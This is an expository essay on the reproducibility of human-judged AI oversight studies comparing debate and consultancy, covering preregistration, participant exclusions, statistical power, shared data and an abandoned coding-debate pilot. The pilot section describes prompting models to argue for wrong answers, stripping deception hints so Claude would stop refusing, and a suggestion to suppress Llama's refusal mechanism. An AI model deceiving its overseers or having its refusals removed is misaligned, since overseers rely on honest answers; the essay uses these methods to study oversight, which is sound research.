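Researchers could test whether model judgments track human ones by generating 300 transcripts, half debates and half consultancies, without using any model to select them. Ten people would judge each transcript, and each model would judge it in both answer orders and state a probability. The researchers would then correlate each model's probability on the true answer, averaged over the two orders, with the share of people who chose that answer.

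Even a perfect substitute would fall short of a correlation of one, because ten people give only a rough measure of how a transcript affects people in general. If a share ρ of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between transcripts, the expected correlation between two separate groups of k people is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With k = 10 and ρ = 0.13, the value for the stories in Liu and colleagues' study, the expected correlation between the average scores of two groups of ten people is 0.60. A model that correlated with the human scores at 0.60 would predict them as well as a second group of ten people would. A model that predicted people's long-run average perfectly would reach 0.77, the square root of 0.60. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that the model mostly fails on different transcripts than people do. At six judgments per person and the panel prices used earlier, the 3,000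 human judgments would cost about $6,000 before fees.

GPT-4-Turbo and people have already judged the same transcripts in Khan's main test, where people were wrong on 161 of 953. As a first step, researchers could use these existing judgments to check whether the model was wrong more often on those 161 than on the rest. Because each transcript had only one human reader, the check would detect a strong overlap in mistakes but couldn't measure it precisely.

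People and the model judge might agree on ordinary transcripts but disagree once debaters are trained, because training teaches debaters whatever persuades the judge. The paired experiment should include a second set of transcripts, for which debaters write 16 versions of each argument and submit the one the model judge rates most convincing. If people and the model agree on the ordinary transcripts but not on the second set, researchers could use the model to compare formats, but a developer could not assume that debaters trained to persuade it would be safe for people to judge.

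## What makes a study repeatable

To check whether GPT-4-Turbo and people fail on the same debates, researchers need a file that pairs each person's verdict with the transcript they read. Outsiders can check a published result more thoroughly if they can get files like this. They can rerun the analysis on the original data, repeat the study with new people, or look for the same finding with a different design.

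### Three ways to check a result

Rerunning an analysis shows whether the published figures follow from the data and whether another explanation fits equally well, but not whether other judges would have behaved the same way. Repeating the procedure with new judges tests that, but any flaw in the procedure will mislead researchers again. A study with a different design may expose the flaw, but if its result disagrees with the earlier one, researchers can't easily tell which of the many changes was responsible.

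Outside researchers have reanalysed oversight studies at least twice. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the conversations from Bowman's chatbot experiment. They relied on Bowman's team for the transcripts, including those from the team's own repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code behind Wen's study.

Only the original teams seem to have repeated their oversight experiments, and they changed things such as the model or the instructions when they did. No team appears to have run another team's procedure with its own judges yet.

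Different designs are much more common. Debate beat consultancy by ten points among Michael's judges when people did the arguing, and by about the same margin among Khan's and Rahman's judges. Among Carro's judges, the final scores differed by nine points. These results agree more closely than the studies' precision would suggest, since Carro's gap is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Debate also had no lead among Michael's judges when GPT-4 did the arguing, so agreement between four designs does not guarantee that a fifth will agree.

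### What a published plan can and can't do

Recchia and colleagues preregistered their study of freelancers who checked AI answers, half of them with a list of research questions written by the AI system. The plan specified three measures: the number of correct answers, the final log-odds people assigned to the right answer, and how much those log-odds rose. It also split recruitment into two waves for practical reasons.

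In the first wave, the 67 freelancers who finished did significantly worse on all three measures with the list of AI-written research questions than without it (p-values from .018 to .029). Among the 39 in the second wave, the list made no detectable difference. When both waves were combined, none of the differences was significant. The plan had committed the team to testing all 106 people, so the team reported the first-wave result as exploratory. Without a plan, a team could have stopped after 67 people and announced that AI-written research questions harm oversight.

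The list's effect on the final log-odds differed between the waves by about 0.33, with a standard error of roughly 0.23, so chance could explain the disagreement. However, the plan also included a second analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions, and in it people with the list improved slightly less than the others (p = .010). Preregistering both tests did not settle whether the list does a little harm, but it lets readers see that the team planned them before it had any data.

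A plan can also be too vague to limit what researchers do. Liu and colleagues planned to exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but did not define either check. They later added the reading-speed rule, which accounts for 29 of the 31 judges they removed. They list this among five departures from the plan and give a reason for each. Another departure was releasing the study in four stages instead of two, over 14 days, to have more chances to catch data problems. Releasing a study in stages does no harm if the team checks only data quality between stages and keeps to a fixed total, which was 400 here. A team that looked at the verdicts could stop as soon as the result seemed favourable.

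Liu and colleagues also dropped a planned hypothesis, that people and language models judge differently, because they thought it less important than comparing the four manipulative styles. They did publish six models' verdicts on every debate, which allows a rough comparison. On the four plain debates, the models were right in 13 of 24 verdicts (54 per cent), close to people's 51 per cent. But on the quarterback and necklace stories, the models were right in five of 12 verdicts, while people were right 75 per cent of the time. On the briefcase and trophy stories, the models were right in eight of 12 verdicts and people 32 per cent of the time. Four debates are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that people and models find different cases hard. The manipulated debates would be a poor test of this, because the team had kept only those that swayed a model.

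### How 493 participants became 373

Small decisions about which participants to keep can change a sample a great deal. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether ten written accounts of events, such as an operation or a car accident, were truthful, when half were deceptive. Each account came with a prediction from an invented AI lie detector and the detector's confidence. The team randomly assigned participants to a detector that was right either 54 or 89 per cent of the time. People followed the accurate detector more than the inaccurate one, but they went against its predictions more when its confidence was higher, especially when it labelled the account a lie.

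The table shows how the team got from the people it recruited on Prolific to the people it analysed.

| Reason for removal | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| (Recruited) | | 493 |
| Set two sliders wrongly | 66 | 427 |
| Did not recall the detector's accuracy | 52 | 375 |
| Finished unusually fast | 0 | 375 |
| Gave the same answer more than three times in a row | 2 | 373 |

The slider check told participants to set one slider to −20 and another to 33. A few reported that a slider might have shifted slightly after they submitted it, so the team accepted answers within two points of the target. This was sensible, because an exact rule would have removed careful people for a software fault. But the team made the change after hearing from participants, and it affected the sample. The paper describes the change, so readers can assess it, and a count of removals under both rules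 would show them how much it mattered.

The recall check could have affected the findings more. The experiment varied the detector's accuracy, and people who forgot it were probably the least influenced by it. If they were not influenced at all, dropping 52 of the 427 people who passed the slider check would make the measured effect of accuracy about 14 per cent larger. If 89 per cent is also easier to remember than 54 per cent, the check would remove more people from the 54 per cent group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking people to recall the figure before the task begins and showing it again to anyone who gets it wrong.

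The speed rule removed nobody, possibly because no one could have finished fast enough to trigger it. It applied to anyone who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average. If a few people take very long, the standard deviation can exceed half the average time, and the cut-off then falls below zero.

The exclusions also reduced the study's power. Loconte and colleagues had calculated that they needed 454 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. With the 373 who remained, the chance falls to roughly 90 per cent. To keep 454 at the same rate of exclusion, they would have had to recruit about 600.

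A sample can also meet a team's published minimum and still be too small for the comparison readers care about. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, or 40 for each of their five procedures, to test whether the procedures' effects depended on what judges believed beforehand, assuming a medium-sized effect. With 40 people per procedure, a study can reliably detect a gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy only if the gap is at least about 31 points. The team recruited well over twice its minimum, but still had too few participants to reliably detect a ten-point gap.

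### What the repositories hold

Most of the teams above say they have shared their materials. The table lists what is available according to each paper or its repository description.

| Study | Published materials |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Plan, list of departures, code, all 68 debates, anonymised responses, full questionnaire |
| Recchia and colleagues | Plan, code and data |
| Loconte and colleagues | Plan, data, materials and analysis code |
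| Khan and colleagues | Debates from the human trial, code, judging website |
| Michael and colleagues | Data, code, 28 transcripts printed in the paper |
| Rahman and colleagues | Code and data |
| Carro and colleagues | Code and data |

Studies that release "code and data" vary widely in what they include. To rerun the main analysis, a reader needs every verdict, with the judge's confidence and an anonymous label showing which verdicts came from the same person. Without the labels, readers can't estimate how much the judges differed or how much repeated judgments by the same person reduce the effective sample size.

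UCL DARK, a research group at University College London, maintains *LLM Debate*, the repository for Khan's study. It includes compressed files of the debates that people judged, code for the website where they judged them, and an example script for running a human trial. With these files, another team could show the same debates to new people. But the repository's description does not mention the judges' verdicts, which the team would need to recalculate the original error rates.

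The experiment is far easier to repeat with models than with people. The repository's short script runs every procedure on ten questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in all the roles. One reader used the code to run 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in about four hours for about $60. Judges' wages for the 953 human verdicts in the main test came to roughly $5,000. This difference in cost helps explain why outsiders rerun the model experiments but not the human ones.

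Where a team stores its data also matters, because a laboratory can rename or delete its own repository. New York University's archive has a separate record for the study of student debaters, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (2023), which should outlast the project.

### The coding debates that New York University dropped

Repositories hold studies that worked well enough to publish. A team at New York University's Alignment Research Group described in detail a study that it abandoned, which is less common.

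The study aimed to test debate where the judge lacks a skill, not just access to a text. In the earlier experiments with short stories, judges would usually have found the answer if they could have read the story. This study instead asked people who could not program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the output the function would produce. The functions came from two collections of programming problems, and GPT-4 generated the wrong outputs. Judges could question the models and look things up with a search box.

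The team hired five non-programmers through Pareto, the company that had found Khan's judges. Each did two debates and two consultancies per pilot, for a total of ten of each.

The first pilot used simple programming questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus. The team tried several ways to make the models lie better. Claude refused to help when the instructions hinted at deception, so the team removed every such hint. It also gave the honest and dishonest models identical instructions, because different instructions had produced differences in style that could have revealed which model was lying. For the second pilot, it gave each model a step-by-step record of the code running and had another copy of Claude alter the dishonest model's record to support the wrong output. None of this helped much. The models could not argue competently for wrong answers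 to easy questions, and on hard questions even the models defending the right answer made too many mistakes.

The team recognised the problem from the consultancy results. Accuracy in consultancy is

½a + ½r,

where a is the share of right advice that judges accept and r is the share of wrong advice they reject. If judges accept 90 per cent of right advice but a capable liar fools them 40 per cent of the time, as human consultants did in Michael's study, accuracy is 75 per cent and debate has room to improve on it. If the liar is so clumsy that judges reject 95 per cent of wrong advice, accuracy is above 90 per cent. Debate can then add little, and the experiment no longer resembles the situation it was meant to represent, in which an AI system knows far more than its overseer and can exploit the difference. The researchers therefore considered the set-up invalid. They did not treat the pilots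 as evidence against debate.

Ten consultancies can reveal only a gross failure. About five of them have a dishonest consultant, and if judges would normally be fooled in 40 per cent of those, there is about an 8 per cent chance that they would be fooled in none. The researchers had better evidence in the transcripts, where the models made obvious errors. The judges may also have contributed to the result, since all five had worked on Khan's experiments and so probably had practice with lying models, even though they couldn't read code.

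Publishing the failure saved other teams from having to discover for themselves that commercial models, which developers train to be honest and helpful, lied poorly on this task. The researchers suggested that AI companies might succeed with internal models not trained to refuse, or that someone could retrain an open model such as Llama 3. Publication also drew responses that a paper reporting only a later, successful set-up would not have. One reader replied that suppressing the part of Llama's computation that produces refusals might be enough. Another asked how the team had chosen the judges and why they had searched so little (they opened fewer than one website per question on average).

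Unpublished failures also distort what readers believe about published studies. Suppose debate's true lead is five points, and many teams each test it with 100 judgments per method. A measured difference must reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. If teams published only their significant results, the average published lead would be about 16 points, more than three times the true one.

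### Models that disappear and judges who return

Even a complete release may not let another team repeat an oversight study, because the AI system is part of the experiment. The commands in the repository for Khan's study use Claude 2.1 and a November 2023 preview of GPT-4. Once a developer switches off a model, nobody can generate new debates with it. A study that uses a newer model instead tests a different question, because a more capable debater may argue better for both sides.

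Saving a model's output makes some studies repeatable after the model is no longer available. Liu and colleagues released their 68 debates because they could not regenerate a model's output exactly, and new judges could still read those debates. Saved transcripts don't help when judges question the model themselves, as in Michael's and Rahman's experiments, because each new judge will ask something the model never answered.

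Teams also hire people whom other teams cannot, such as the members of New York University's 2023 debating team or the 21 judges who got through Khan's training. Another team could still follow the same steps to find and train similar people. Anyone can recruit from a public panel, but its members and their habits change. For example, chatbot use has spread on MTurk.

Teams also rehire the same small pools of good judges. The five people in the coding pilots had already judged for Khan, which saved the team most of the training but means that the two projects are not independent evidence about people. If two studies use the same 21 judges, the second does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judges, whereas using 42 different judges across the two would halve that part of the variance. Any peculiar habit of the shared judges will appear in both sets of results and look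 like a confirmed finding.

### Repeat studies in language research

In the ReproHum project, Anya Belz and colleagues planned for many laboratories to repeat published experiments in which people assessed the output of language software. They reported in 2023, in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, that only 13 per cent of the papers they considered had enough obtainable information, and low enough barriers to repetition, to be candidates. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws that made an exact repeat of doubtful value. They changed the project so that each experiment would be standardised before two laboratories repeated it.

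Oversight researchers would also have to choose between repeating a study exactly and changing part of it. An exact repeat of Liu and colleagues' study, in which the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories, would not show whether speaking order affected the verdicts. A better repeat would reverse the order for half of the judges and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

### What to report

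- **Exclusions at every step, under the planned rule and the rule the team used.** Loconte and colleagues lost 120 people in stages and loosened one rule along the way.
- **Every departure from the plan, with the reason.** Most of the judges that Liu and colleagues excluded fell to a rule that was not in their plan.
- **Results for each wave of recruitment as well as the total.** Recchia's first wave suggested harm that the second did not show.
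- **Each verdict, with the judge's confidence and an anonymous label for the judge.** The description of the repository for Khan's study lists the debates but not the verdicts.
- **The exact text that each judge read.** Liu and colleagues' debates will remain usable after the models that wrote them have gone.
- **The model's dated version and its full instructions.** In the coding pilots, a hint of deception in the instructions was enough to make Claude refuse.
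- **How the team found and tested its judges, and which earlier studies they took part in.** The judges in the coding pilots had practised on Khan's experiments.
- **How often judges rejected wrong advice in consultancy.** The New York team learned from its consultancy results that its liars were too weak to test anything.
- **Set-ups the team tried and abandoned, and why.** Nobody needs to spend money rediscovering what the coding pilots found.
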